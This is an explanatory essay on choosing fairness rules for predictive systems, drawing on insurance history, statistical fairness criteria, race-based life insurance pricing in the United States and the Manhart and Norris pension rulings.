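# Choosing a fairness rule for AI when accurate prediction conflicts with anti-discrimination

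## The conflict between accurate prediction and equal treatment

A fairness rule is a standard for how a predictive system may treat groups whose average outcomes differ. Insurers use predictions to set prices, courts to decide whom to detain, and welfare offices to decide whom to investigate. The groups in their data rarely have the same base rate, which is how often the predicted outcome occurs in a group. When base rates differ, an accurate system gives the groups different average scores. A system that gives every group the same average score must be wrong on average about at least one of them, and that error harms someone. The conflict is sharpest over protected characteristics, which are traits such as race or sex for which the law restricts treating people differently.

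Insurers faced this problem long before computer scientists did. Fröhlich and Williamson (2023) argue in *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning* that the older debate over fair insurance prices already covered most of the issues in the newer debate over fair algorithms. Insurance is also a useful case because its trade-offs are in money, which makes it possible to see who pays whom.

### How an insurance pool works

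Suppose a driver has a one-in-ten chance each year of a crash that costs 4,000. The expected cost is 400 a year, but the actual cost in any year is either nothing or 4,000. If 10,000 such drivers pay into a common fund and their crashes are independent, they can expect about 1,000 crashes a year, and the cost per member will nearly always be within about 25 of 400. Each member can therefore exchange the gamble for a premium of about 400, to which a real insurer adds its expenses and profit. As Frees and Huang (2021) explain in *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary*, pooling removes most of a member's uncertainty without changing the expected loss.

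When all the members of a car insurance pool run the same risk, those who do not crash pay for those who do, and they share only luck. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this chance solidarity, and it is part of every form of insurance. A pool can also include subsidies. Under risk solidarity, people with low expected losses pay more than they cost so that people with high expected losses can pay less. Under income solidarity, the subsidy goes to people with low incomes whatever their risk, which Fröhlich and Williamson consider more like a tax. In the long argument about fair premiums, "solidarity" means risk solidarity, the principle that people with low expected losses should subsidise people with high ones.

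### Two prices for two groups of drivers

Suppose a second group of drivers joins, as large as the first, each with a 15 percent chance of crashing and an expected yearly cost of 600. An insurer that can tell the groups apart could charge them 400 and 600, or charge everyone 500. The insurer collects the same total and pays the same claims either way, but under the single price each low-risk driver pays 100 more than their expected cost and each high-risk driver pays 100 less.

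The prices of 400 and 600 satisfy actuarial fairness, the principle that each person's premium should equal the expected cost of insuring that person, before expenses. Competition pushes insurers towards it. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) points out that a company without rivals could go on charging everyone 500. But if a rival offers 450 to low-risk drivers only, those drivers switch, and the first company is left with high-risk drivers, who cost 600 each but pay 500. Economists call this adverse selection. The company has to copy its rival or lose money, so risk classification (grouping people by expected loss and charging each group differently) spreads through the market whether or not anyone thinks it fair.

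Insurers have usually had a moral argument for pricing by risk as well as a commercial one. In 1909 the Kansas insurance regulator held that a rating was not unfairly discriminatory if it treated similar people the same. If "similar" means similar in expected cost, the single price of 500 breaks this rule because it charges people with different expected costs the same amount. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, also note that people who bear the cost of their own risk have a reason to reduce it. *That's Not Fair* (2025), a study of an insurance organisation set up by government, raises the related concern that subsidised premiums weaken people's responsibility for containing risk. The incentive argument applies only where policyholders can change what the insurer is pricing. A premium that rises with speed may lead a driver to slow down, but nobody can change their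 ancestry to lower a premium.

Defenders of solidarity start from that second sort of case. They argue that people do not choose most of what makes them expensive to insure, and that accurate prices can make cover unaffordable for those who need it most. The strength of this argument depends on the product. Frees and Huang observe that many countries regard health insurance as a social good that everyone should have access to, while life insurance more often counts as an ordinary commodity. They also list factors that affect whether the public tolerates a rating variable: whether people control it, whether it changes over a lifetime (everyone is young once, so pricing by age partly evens out), how well it predicts losses, whether it causes them, whether its use repeats an old prejudice, and whether it discourages something useful, such as taking part in genetic research.

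Fröhlich and Williamson doubt that control is a factual matter, although it sounds like the factual item on that list. Almost anyone can physically move out of an earthquake zone, but moving would cost some people most of what they own, so whether they control the risk depends on what one may reasonably demand of them. Their other example is smoking. Life insurers widely began to charge smokers more only in the 1980s, although researchers had known since the 1960s that smokers died much younger. Fröhlich and Williamson attribute the delay to the social acceptability of smoking. Barry and Charpentier attribute it to lasting doubt about causation, since the statistician Ronald Fisher had argued that genes might incline people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Both explanations could be true, and on either one, mortality figures alone did not determine what insurers charged.

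An insurer can also set prices between the two extremes. Zhang and colleagues define a number α, the smallest permissible ratio between the lowest and the highest premium among people who are alike in every permitted risk factor. At α = 1 they all pay the same, and at α = 0 there is no limit. The accurate prices in the driver example have a ratio of two to three, so α has no effect unless it exceeds 0.67. At α = 0.8, an insurer that breaks even could charge about 444 and 556, and each low-risk driver would subsidise high-risk drivers by 44, instead of 100 under equal prices. Zhang and colleagues cite survey research in which the public leans towards this sort of compromise, accepting some subsidy as long as prices broadly follow risk, but someone still has to choose the value of α.

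### From pooled risk to individual prices

Insurance existed before the idea that people should each pay for their own risk. In Fröhlich and Williamson's account, industrial accidents multiplied between roughly 1870 and 1910, and the yearly totals proved regular, though nobody could predict who would be hurt next. Until then, courts had treated each accident as somebody's fault, but collective insurance treated accidents as a predictable cost of industry. Since everyone was equally unable to foresee their own fate, equal contributions seemed fair.

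*Insurance, Big Data and Changing Conceptions of Fairness* (Barry, 2020) traces how actuaries' idea of fairness changed, using the proceedings of the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body. Over the twentieth century, its members slowly came to see fairness as the scientific adjustment of premiums to "individual risks". The economist Kenneth Arrow gave actuarial fairness its modern formulation in 1963, but until about the 1970s actuaries still applied it to classes. A driver paid the average for drivers of that kind, and nobody claimed that the average described the individual driver.

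By the 1980s some actuaries hoped that computers would close the gap. Barry and Charpentier express the ambition as a formula. Let $Y$ be a person's yearly loss and $\Theta$ a variable that would characterise the person's risk perfectly. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}[Y] = E\big[\operatorname{Var}[Y \mid \Theta]\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big[E[Y \mid \Theta]\big].$$

The first term is the variation due to luck that remains when the risk is known, and the insurer carries it. The second is the variation in expected cost, which policyholders carry through their different premiums. Better data move variance from the first term to the second. If $\Theta$ is the drivers' group membership, the total variance is 1,750,000, and the difference between a premium of 400 and one of 600 accounts for 10,000 of it, or less than 1 percent. One group pays 50 percent more than the other, although the insurer can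 still barely predict which drivers will crash.

Part of the pressure for more individual prices came from civil-rights and feminist campaigners, who objected to pricing people by the average of their race or sex. Insurers turned increasingly to data on behaviour, such as the speed and acceleration recorded by a device in the car. Fröhlich and Williamson describe the end point as groups of one, in which no one subsidises anyone else's risk. But Barry and Charpentier reported in 2022 that pricing models had not changed significantly and that few new products had got past the pilot stage. In *The revolution that did not happen*, François and Voldoire (2022) found that French car insurers had experimented with such devices and concluded that pricing with big data was not profitable, at least in the short and medium term. Moral reluctance played only a secondary part in the insurers' decisions.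 Zhang and colleagues (2026) call algorithmic pricing central to modern insurance, so the French result may already be out of date.

### The criteria in words and symbols

Computer scientists have turned the competing intuitions into statistical criteria. Below, $X$ stands for the inputs a system receives about a person, $S$ for the person's group, $Y$ for the outcome, $\hat{Y}$ for the score or premium, and $D = 1$ for a decision to flag the person as high-risk. The sign $\perp$ means that two quantities are statistically independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other.

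| Term | Meaning | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often the predicted outcome occurs in a group | $P(Y=1 \mid S=s)$ |
| Calibration within groups | Among people with the same score, the outcome occurs as often as the score says, in every group | $E[Y \mid \hat{Y}=y, S=s] = y$ for all $y$ and $s$ |
| Demographic parity | Scores, prices or decisions have the same distribution in every group | $\hat{Y} \perp S$ |
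| Conditional demographic parity | Demographic parity among people who are alike in a stated list $L$ of legitimate risk factors | $\hat{Y} \perp S \mid L$ |
| Error-rate balance | False positives and false negatives are equally frequent in every group | $P(D=1 \mid Y=0, S=s)$ and $P(D=0 \mid Y=1, S=s)$ do not vary with $s$ |
| Proxy variable | A permitted input $Z$ that carries information about a protected characteristic | $P(S=s \mid Z=z) \neq P(S=s)$ for some $z$ |

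Where the outcome is a sum of money, the group's average cost, $E[Y \mid S=s]$, takes the place of the base rate.

The criteria give different results if crashes depend only on how far people drive. Suppose that, in both groups, people who drive little cost 300 a year and people who drive a lot cost 700. Three quarters of the first group drive little, compared with one quarter of the second, so the group averages are still 400 and 600.

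An insurer that prices by distance, at 300 and 700, meets calibration within groups, because drivers who pay 300 cost 300 on average whichever group they belong to. It also meets conditional demographic parity, with distance as the one legitimate factor, but not demographic parity, because the groups' average premiums remain 400 and 600. A flat price of 500 meets demographic parity but not calibration within groups, because members of the first group pay 500 and cost 400 on average.

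Some work uses a looser version of demographic parity. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) defines it only as groups paying the same average premium. It cites Ireland's private health insurance, where everyone on a plan pays the same regardless of health, as a strict real-world case. Equal averages are a weak test because an insurer could pass by charging everyone in one group 500, half of the other group 300 and the rest 700.

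Error-rate balance applies to decisions. Suppose the insurer flags everyone who drives a lot, and each group has 4,000 drivers. In the first group, 3,600 people do not crash, and the insurer flags 825 of them, or 23 percent. In the second, 3,400 do not crash, and the insurer flags 2,475, or 73 percent. The false negative rate is higher in the first group, where the insurer fails to flag 56 percent of those who crash, compared with 13 percent in the second. These error rates differ even though the score behind the decisions is perfectly calibrated in both groups. Computer scientists proved in 2016 that when base rates differ, calibration and error-rate balance can both hold only in special cases.

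Distance in this example is also a proxy for group membership, since three out of four people who drive little belong to the first group. One tradition, which Barry and Charpentier trace through American insurance disputes, separates "true" variables, which cause losses, from cheap surrogates for them. On that view, using distance is still acceptable. Institut Louis Bachelier's *A three-pillar governance framework for fair insurance pricing* (2025) describes a similar proposal that adds causation as a third principle beside actuarial fairness and solidarity. Barry and Charpentier are more doubtful, because causation is hard to establish and what people accept as a cause has changed over time.

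### Actuarial fairness as calibration, solidarity as parity

Fröhlich and Williamson connect the two vocabularies by treating a premium as a prediction of loss. Divide a population into classes, and let $G_x$ be the class that contains a person with characteristics $x$. The actuarially fair premium is then

$$\hat{Y}_{af}(x) = E[Y \mid X \in G_x],$$

the average loss of the class. By construction it is calibrated with respect to those classes. Actuaries know a close relative of this property from the accounts: Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, describe calibrated premiums as premiums whose income matches claims, on average, inside each group of people who pay similar amounts. Solidarity corresponds to demographic parity. If an insurer makes the price independent of one characteristic after another, it ends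 up charging everyone the same.

If the whole population is a single class, the formula gives every driver the same "actuarially fair" premium of 500, which is full solidarity. Prices spread out as the classes get finer, up to the limit of one class per person. Actuarial fairness and solidarity are therefore two ends of one scale, and where a pricing scheme falls on it depends on the classes someone chose.

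A driver from the first group who drives a lot has an expected cost of 500 as a member of the whole population, 400 as a member of the first group, and 700 as someone who drives a lot. All three are correct averages over real sets of people. More data on night driving or type of car would produce further figures, each an average over others who share the recorded traits. Fröhlich and Williamson therefore argue that even an "individual" risk always refers to some reference class, and they quote the legal scholar Kenneth Abraham: "No one has a true expected loss." On their account, a neural network that sets a separate price for each customer still relies on the records of people it places close by, although this group is harder to see.

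Some classifications are more accurate than others. In the example, the expected squared error is 1.75 million under the flat price, 1.74 million with prices by group and 1.71 million with prices by distance. An insurer that knows distances will take customers from one that knows only groups. But the fact that a classification is the most accurate does not establish that it should determine what people pay.

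The distinction between sharing luck and paying a subsidy also depends on which classes the insurer uses. When the insurer records only the group, a low-distance driver in the first group pays 400 and seems to share only luck with the others. Once it also records distance, 100 of that 400 is a subsidy, though nobody's driving or premium has changed.

The mapping is looser on the actuarial side because calibration within groups does not determine how finely an insurer should classify. It holds for the prices of 400 and 600 and also for those of 300 and 700. It would hold even for a perfect forecast, which would leave no insurance because drivers who are going to crash would pay 4,000 and the rest would pay nothing.

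### Where a fairness rule enters an AI system

A developer who never thinks about fairness still ends up with a fairness rule. Fröhlich and Williamson note that training a model to minimise prediction error tends to produce calibration with little or no extra effort, so the default is something close to actuarial fairness, using whatever classes the data happen to support. Choosing to keep or depart from that default is a form of value specification, which means deciding which aims and limits an AI system follows and building them into it. Developers can do this in five places.

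The conflict can start with the choice of target variable, the measured outcome that a model learns to predict. A car insurer can train a model to predict crashes or claims paid. If members of one group tend to repair small dents themselves without filing a claim, they will look like safer drivers in the claims data than they are. A model that is perfectly calibrated for one target will then be wrong for the other.

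The most familiar fairness rule restricts a model's inputs by deleting the group label. This would change nothing for the drivers above, because distance already provides all the information the label could add. Barry and Charpentier call this kind of protection illusory in large data sets, where many neutral-looking variables correlate with the forbidden one. They point to researchers who would rather collect the protected characteristic and use it to check for discrimination.

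Developers can also write the rule into training as a constraint. Zhang and colleagues use α to limit the ratio between premiums. Their program minimizes squared error subject to that limit and to the condition that each risk class covers its own expected claims. This at least makes the compromise visible as a number that a regulator could set or dispute.

A fourth place to intervene is the decision threshold, the score above which an office investigates someone or a court detains them. An office or court can change the threshold without changing the model. Setting a different threshold for each group can equalize false-positive rates, but it means treating two people with the same score differently because of their group.

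A general-purpose language model has no single score or cut-off for a given task, so its developers and the companies that deploy it describe in ordinary language how it should treat people. These instructions leave more room for interpretation than a formula would. An instruction to treat all drivers equally could mean charging everyone the same price or charging the same price for the same distance. Someone in the example who drives little would pay 500 under the first reading and 300 under the second.

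## Life insurance priced by race in the United States

In the 1870s American insurers began selling small life policies, called industrial insurance, to working-class families. Agents collected premiums of a few cents a week at the door. Wolff (2011), in *The Money Value of Risk*, puts the average policy at about $100, just enough for a burial. Prudential entered the market in 1875, and Metropolitan Life and John Hancock followed in 1879. Prudential and Metropolitan at first charged Black and white customers the same rates. Wiggins (2013), in *Managing Risk, Managing Race*, doubts that they did so on principle, because hardly any Black families could afford ordinary life insurance and Prudential had not considered that they might buy the new kind.

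In 1881 Prudential studied its policyholders by race and found that mortality was about 50 percent higher among Black customers. *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (Heen, 2009), citing a company history, reports that Prudential's secretary, John Dryden, sent agents new terms that March. New Black adult customers would get one third less cover for the same weekly premium, and the premium for a Black child would rise from three cents to five. Dryden gave "excessive mortality" as the reason. Metropolitan, which had recently stopped accepting Black applicants, began accepting them again later that year, also at two thirds of the benefits it gave white customers.

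Cutting a benefit by a third amounts to raising its price by half, as Lynch notes in *Equations and Inequality*, a review of Wiggins's later book on the subject. If one group dies at 1.5 times the rate of another and receives two thirds of the benefit, expected annual claims per person are the same for both. So if Prudential's figures were right, its new terms were close to actuarially fair with race as the class, and roughly calibrated within groups. In that case, an objection to the terms has to rest on something other than inaccuracy.

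### The Massachusetts law of 1884

Julius Chappelle, the only Black member of the Massachusetts House, introduced a bill against race-based life insurance rates, and the state enacted it in 1884. Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan and Minnesota passed similar laws by 1895. Rhode Island did too but later repealed its law, and historians disagree on whether New Jersey acted in 1894 or 1902.

The act began by prohibiting any distinction in premiums between white and Black customers. It then forbade companies to charge Black customers more than white customers of the "same age, sex, general condition of health and prospect of longevity". A company that turned down a Black applicant had to supply, on request, a certificate from its examining physician stating that the refusal was based on health and prospect of longevity, judged as they would be for a white person, and had nothing to do with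 colour. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 122* still had this wording in February 2026, with a maximum fine of $100.

Read alone, the opening prohibition removes race from pricing altogether. The comparison that follows is weaker. It amounts to conditional demographic parity, as described in the previous section, with prospect of longevity as one of the legitimate risk factors. But longevity is what a life insurer is trying to predict. Two people of the same age with the same prospect of longevity have about the same expected cost, so requiring insurers to charge them the same is roughly actuarial fairness.

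The comparison therefore forbids more or less depending on how a company estimates life expectancy. A doctor who examines a Black man and a white man may well find them equally likely to reach seventy. A clerk who uses separate mortality tables for each race will almost never find two such applicants equally likely to do so, so the comparison would permit Prudential's one-third cut.

The state's insurance commissioner, John Tarbox, complained in 1887 that the law "forbids a proper distinction", and said equal terms would be right only if the races lived equally long on average. Katzenstein (2019), in *A Simple Act of Justice*, quotes him as typical of the insurers' side, which held that pricing by a real difference in risk was not discrimination. She argues that the campaigners disputed the companies' private power to decide who counted as a similar risk, but agreed that people with different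 risks should pay different amounts. In her view, that agreement left no room to ask what Black Americans were owed for the conditions that had shortened their lives.

In *The Requirements of Risk*, Bouk reaches a similar conclusion from later events. He argues that insurers continued to believe that differences in risk required discrimination, and that this belief eventually undermined the state bans. Tarbox's complaint suggests that this conclusion is too harsh on the opening prohibition, which he took to rule out race-based rates whatever the mortality figures showed. The conclusion fits the clause on refusals much better, because that clause allowed a company to reject someone for a poor prospect of longevity and left the company's own physician to certify it.

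### How equal prices led to exclusion

The insurers protested and then stopped soliciting Black customers in Massachusetts. As other states passed similar laws, Prudential stopped soliciting them everywhere. Because agents sold the insurance door to door, this came close to refusing to sell it to Black customers. In 1900 Prudential's own history reported that the company accepted Black applicants on equal terms but had comparatively few because it did not seek them.

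After the law abolished the difference in price, insurers had an incentive to avoid Black customers, whose expected cost was still higher. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a white policyholder costs an insurer 100, a Black policyholder costs 150, and one customer in ten is Black. The single price that covers all claims is 105. An insurer that keeps Black customers away can charge 100 and undercut any rival that serves everyone. Adverse selection usually starts when customers leave, but here it started with companies avoiding customers. Nothing obliged a company to seek customers who cost more than they paid.

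New York's 1891 law banned race-based refusals as well as race-based prices. Lynch found a newspaper report from that year in which executives of Metropolitan and John Hancock told state legislators at an open hearing that they did not care whether the ban passed, and explained how they would get round it. Wiggins describes instructions from Prudential to its New York branches that discouraged Black applicants without requiring agents to refuse anyone. Agents could not solicit Black applicants and earned no commission if one bought a policy. They could hand over an application form but could not help to fill it in, at a time when fewer than half of people of colour could read and write. The applicant then had to pass a medical examination, which white applicants could often skip.

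The same thing happened in 1935, when New York outlawed paying agents less for policies sold to Black customers. In response, Metropolitan stopped soliciting Black customers in the state for any kind of life insurance. When a Black policyholder in Brooklyn complained in 1938 that he could not buy more cover from his local agent, the company replied that the collectors it now sent to Black households had no authority to sell insurance to anyone. It added that he could apply at a district office.

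Heen's figures also allow a rough comparison of two companies. An actuary who testified for John Hancock said it never had separate rates, but the company did not solicit Black customers until about 1953 and until then paid agents no commission on their policies. About 550,000 of the roughly 70 million industrial policies it sold up to 1967, or 0.8 percent, went to Black customers. Metropolitan kept selling to Black customers, though for long periods on worse terms, and they made up 12.5 percent of its insured lives in a study covering 1911 to 1916. The figures cover different years, and one counts policies while the other counts people, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. A regulator who checked only the price lists would have judged John Hancock the fairer company.

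Black-owned insurers took much of the business that the white companies did not want. In 1939 there were 67 of them, with about 8,000 employees. The economist Gunnar Myrdal, who studied American race relations in those years, thought they were a poor substitute for fair treatment by the large companies.

### Hoffman's statistics and his critics

Prudential also answered the state laws in print. In 1894 it hired Frederick Hoffman, a young German immigrant who had written on race statistics for a popular magazine, and two years later he published *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*. Hoffman collected official counts of deaths, disease, arrests and property for whole cities and states, whereas earlier writers on race had measured skulls. Wiggins considers these counts far more reliable than the older data. Hoffman found that at most ages Black Americans died at nearly twice the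 rate of white Americans. He attributed this to inherited traits and low morals, predicted that the race would die out, and concluded that neither charity nor public spending could prevent it.

Kelly Miller, a mathematician at Howard University, published a rebuttal to Hoffman in 1897. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois objected that Hoffman "continually forgets" the "unusual disadvantages" of Black Americans. Lynch takes this to mean that Hoffman's analysis was at fault, not his statistics, which seems right. Nearly every Black person in the tables had lived through slavery or in the poverty that followed it, so comparing death rates by race could not separate the effect of ancestry from the effect of the conditions people had to live in. Heen notes that Hoffman later tied cancer and tuberculosis in the general population to social and environmental conditions, but he had not reasoned that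 way about Black mortality.

Insurers did not need Hoffman's biological explanation, however, because a mortality table predicts claims equally well whether people die early from heredity or from bad housing. According to Wiggins, leading actuaries had conceded by the 1930s that the differences in mortality were largely social in origin, yet race-based pricing continued. Bouk likewise finds that in the early twentieth century insurers developed new scientific justifications, distinct from the traditional racist ones, and gathered a great deal of data on Black mortality in the process.

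Metropolitan's use of race in pricing changed over time. In 1894 it began charging Black customers the same premiums as white customers, because it had decided this was safe if every Black applicant passed a full medical examination. In 1907 new tables showed that Black policyholders were still dying at much higher rates. The company's historian later wrote that to keep premiums equal "would have been discrimination against the whites". Metropolitan created a separate set of plans for "substandard" risks, and when it did sell a Black customer a standard policy, it recovered the expected loss by paying the agent no commission.

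Its concern for accuracy was selective. In its data for 1911 to 1916, white men aged 35 to 44 died at a rate more than 72 percent above that of white women the same age, while Black men in that age group died at a rate 20 percent above that of white men. The industrial companies nevertheless charged men and women the same and treated white men as standard risks. Heen concludes that insurers tended to disregard mortality differences that did not match the existing social hierarchy. Administrative habit might explain some of this, but the companies' own figures did not require them to classify by race and ignore sex.

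### Equal rates after 1948

In 1947 a union of office workers began a letter-writing campaign against race discrimination in insurance, adding to a decade of pressure from civil rights groups. The next year Metropolitan began to equalise future death benefits on its existing industrial policies and stopped selling substandard plans, although the mortality gap remained. In 1939 a committee of state insurance regulators had reported that Black industrial policyholders died at a rate 83 percent above the white rate on average, a larger gap than the roughly 50 percent that had led Prudential to introduce race-based rates.

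Heen attributes the change mainly to the discrediting of biological theories of race after the Second World War and to the growth of the civil rights movement. It also helped that death rates had fallen for everyone, which let Metropolitan equalise its terms while improving them for all its customers. White policyholders' premiums may have fallen less than they otherwise would have, but none of their premiums rose.

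*Racial Discrimination in Life Insurance* (Gale, Logue and colleagues, 2022) gives more weight to a narrowing of the mortality gap. The two accounts partly measure different things. The gap in life expectancy between white and non-white Americans was 14.6 years at the start of the twentieth century and shrank substantially by 1960, but the ratio of their death rates could remain high.

In 1961 actuaries from several companies worked with state regulators on a single industrial mortality table for all races. They based it on deaths among white policyholders at eighteen companies and added margins, partly to allow for the racial mix of each company's customers. Those margins spread the higher expected cost of Black policyholders over everyone, which is solidarity in the insurance sense. Heen thinks lasting reform depended on such collective action, because a law in one state had only led companies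 to withdraw or find a less visible method.

Many old policies stayed in force on their original terms. In a 1988 survey, 22 companies said they were still collecting race-based premiums on them. Lawsuits followed, and American General agreed to pay $206 million in 2000, MetLife (the former Metropolitan) up to $160 million in 2002, and John Hancock $24.4 million in 2009.

### If the mortality figures are sound

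People may condemn race-based rates for any of three reasons, which lead to different rules if the figures are accurate.

Metropolitan's later data show that Black men's excess mortality was more than 100 percent at ages 15 to 24, about 16 percent in late middle age, and negative after 75. If Prudential's customers followed a similar pattern in 1881, a uniform cut of one third was too harsh on people who joined in middle age, even by the company's own standard. Better statistics would fix this problem, so someone who objected only to the bad statistics would have to accept a carefully graded table of rates by race and age.

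Du Bois's point that injustice produced the racial difference in death rates holds even if the data are accurate. A premium based on that difference then charges people for the harm that slavery and segregation did to them. Lynch calls this "a financial insult on top of a societal injury". The argument is strong, but it does not settle who should pay instead. An insurer could reply that it did not cause the harm, and that equal rates would shift the cost to white industrial policyholders, who were mostly poor themselves. One might answer that the whole country should pay, through taxes or spending on housing and medicine. The argument from injustice also applies to anyone whose life an employer or a government has wrongly shortened, but not to a racial difference with a cause that involved no injustice.

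A third view is that insurers may not use race, even if it predicts mortality perfectly and whatever the cause of the difference. Of the three views, only this one prevents insurers from reopening the question with new evidence. It also requires other policyholders to cover the difference in cost for as long as it lasts. Its defenders must explain why insurers may use age but not race, and say whether the ban extends to proxy variables such as postcodes. The use of proxies later became the main dispute in car insurance.

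American courts have not consistently adopted the third view. In 1949 Wisconsin's state-run life insurance fund rejected James Rancher because he was Black. The insurance commissioner cited a mortality rate among insured Black people that was about 150 percent of the white rate. The state's supreme court ruled against the commissioner in 1953, partly because the fund had not assessed Rancher as an individual, an argument that later became central to disputes over sex-based distinctions. But the court left open the possibility that the commissioner could justify the rejection by showing that race itself was a decisive factor in the higher mortality. The rule therefore depends on what causes the deaths, which is closer to Du Bois's objection than to a flat ban.

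Black customers of Pellerin Life sued over higher premiums, and in 2005 a federal judge found that the company had discriminated on risk and not out of bias. Gale and colleagues report that this was the only such case to end without a settlement, and that the court held that race-based premiums did not violate the Civil Rights Act of 1866 if they rested on sound actuarial data.

### State laws and coverage today

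That leaves most of the regulation to the states. As of 2012, only 17 prohibited insurers from using race to set life insurance rates. Twenty had nothing more specific than a general rule against unfair discrimination, and Louisiana expressly permitted it. Gale and colleagues know of no American life insurer that now openly uses race, even where the law allows it.

They tested whether the laws affect who has life insurance. They used a 2014 Census Bureau survey of about 21,000 Black and white adults aged 25 to 64 and matched each person to a ranking of their state's law as it stood in 2012. They then estimated how the chance of having a policy varied with race, with a strict law, and with the combination of the two. The combination matters most because, if insurers discriminate where the law allows it, Black people should be relatively more likely to have life insurance in the strict states.

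Before adjustment, Black respondents were 10.8 percentage points less likely than white respondents to have life insurance. After adjustment for income, wealth, education, family and similar factors, they were 3.75 points more likely to have it. The adjusted result is roughly what one would expect if insurers ignore race, because Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy and so get a better deal from a uniform price. It could also reflect differences in caution about risk, or the long history of Black-owned insurers.

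Gale and colleagues estimated that a strict law changed the gap between Black and white coverage by only 0.4 points. The margin of error was roughly five points either way, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Overall coverage was about 3.4 points lower in the strict states, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strictly those states regulate other kinds of insurance.

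The survey data reliably show only whether a person has a policy, so the study leaves out its size and price. It counts someone with a small burial policy the same as someone with cover worth several years' income, although steering Black customers towards small policies was one of the industry's older forms of discrimination. If no insurer openly prices by race in any state, the strict and lenient states may differ in law but not in practice. The comparison therefore cannot show what a ban would do in a market like that of 1884, where insurers wanted to price by race and had the mortality tables to do it.

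## Sex in pensions and car insurance

The insurers that priced industrial policies by race charged men and women the same, but pension plans and annuity companies treated them differently. An annuity pays a fixed sum every month until the holder dies, so it costs more to provide to people who live longer, and women on average outlive men.

In the early 1970s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran a pension fund for about 10,000 men and 2,000 women. Men and women who retired at the same age, with the same salary and years of service, received the same monthly pension. Because the average woman would collect it for longer, the department took 14.84 percent more from women's pay than from men's. Marie Manhart and other employees sued in 1973 under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from discriminating against "any individual" because of race, colour, religion,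 sex or national origin. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) that the higher charge broke this law.

### Individuals and averages in Manhart

Both sides accepted that women as a class live longer. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, said that this did not settle the case, because the law protects individuals. If a job requires height, an employer may not reject a tall woman because women are too short on average. "Even a true generalization about the class", he wrote, is not reason enough to disqualify someone it does not fit. Many women at the department would die sooner than the average man, and they would get nothing back for the lower take-home pay they had received throughout their careers.

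The department replied that equal contributions would force men to subsidise women. Stevens agreed that they would to some extent, but pointed out that "when insurance risks are grouped, the better risks always subsidize the poorer risks". Unmarried workers already helped pay for married workers' pensions, and he thought that only habit made one subsidy seem less fair than another. Women also already subsidised men, because the department charged both the same for a death benefit, which is worth less to people who live longer.

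The subsidy was small for each man because there were five men for every woman. If men and women earned similar salaries, a single rate would have raised men's contributions by about 2.5 percent and cut women's by about 11 percent. The 2.5 percent figure may overstate the cost to men, because the plan also paid survivors, and men's widows would tend to collect for longer than women's widowers.

Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissenting, rejected the comparison with job applicants. He argued that an employer can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy labour, but no woman can show in mid-career that she will die before the average man. Because the fund must set contributions before anyone knows who will live long, Burger thought that using reliable averages treated women "as individually as it is possible to do". Justice Harry Blackmun, who joined only the part of the opinion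 about refunds, also thought it unrealistic to demand individual analysis in insurance.

Actuaries had told the Court something similar. *The Manhart Case* (Grubbs, 1978) summarises a brief in which the Society of Actuaries and the American Academy of Actuaries took no side on whether Manhart should win. They explained that pooling works by treating people as members of a class, and warned that adverse selection could be severe if insurers sold annuities at one price to both sexes. Seven members of the Society then wrote to the Court to object that the brief expressed an opinion, that the Society had not followed its own rules for issuing opinions, and that its few drafters might not have represented the full range of actuaries' views.

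The point about classes is hard to dispute as a description of insurance. Every expected loss is an average over some reference class, as Fröhlich and Williamson argue, and the department could not have based anyone's charge on their actual lifespan. But Burger went too far in calling sex the only objective feature on which an employer could reliably base the charge. A fund could also ask about smoking, and Stevens noted that men's heavier smoking might explain a significant part of the longevity gap between men and women. Asking about smoking would produce narrower classes, but each worker would still pay the average for their class.

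### Whether the argument also rules out age

Taken alone, Stevens's argument about individuals would forbid far more than pricing by sex. Suppose two men, aged 65 and 75, each spend the same sum on an annuity. The younger man gets less per month because 65-year-olds have more years left on average. If he dies at 67, he can complain, like a woman at the department who dies young, that he got less money because of a true generalisation that did not fit him. A careful driver in a city with many crashes could make the same kind of complaint. If this complaint were always decisive, insurers could not classify people at all.

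So something else has to explain why sex is off limits and age is not. According to Stevens's opinion, the legal reason is that Congress listed sex in Title VII but not age. The opinion also justifies having such a list on the grounds that sorting workers by race, religion or sex tends to preserve old assumptions about those groups, and that separate mortality tables make it easy to mistake a difference in habits for an innate one. Pricing by age also partly evens out over a lifetime, as Frees and Huang note, while a woman at the department would have paid the surcharge for her whole career.

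Burger's position is harder to defend when applied to race. Stevens observed that a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9. If accuracy justified charging women more for a pension, it would also justify charging white workers more, and paying Black workers' families less for the same life insurance premium. Burger answered only that the exemption he relied on covered sex and not race. That may be a sound reading of the statute, but he gave no reason why accurate averages should be acceptable for sex but not for race.

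Both sides therefore depend on a prior judgement about which averages an employer may use. The argument about individuals and averages explains why someone might resent being classified, but we cannot use it to decide which classifications to forbid.

### Why the rulings bind employers

Arizona offered its employees a retirement plan run by private companies. A woman who chose an annuity received smaller monthly payments than a man who had contributed the same amount. Nathalie Norris, an employee in the plan, sued in 1978. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that paying women smaller retirement benefits violated Title VII, just as charging them larger contributions did.

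Arizona argued that the two annuities were worth the same, because a woman's smaller payments would last longer on average. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied that the values match only if one already uses sex to predict how long each person will live, which *Manhart* had forbidden. The companies' tables separated people of the same age by sex alone and ignored smoking, weight and medical history.

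The state also argued that it was merely passing on what the market offered. Marshall rejected this because Arizona had invited the bids, chosen the companies and signed the contracts, and employees could not invest their deferred wages anywhere else. An employer that cannot find an insurer willing to pay men and women equally must provide the benefit itself or drop it.

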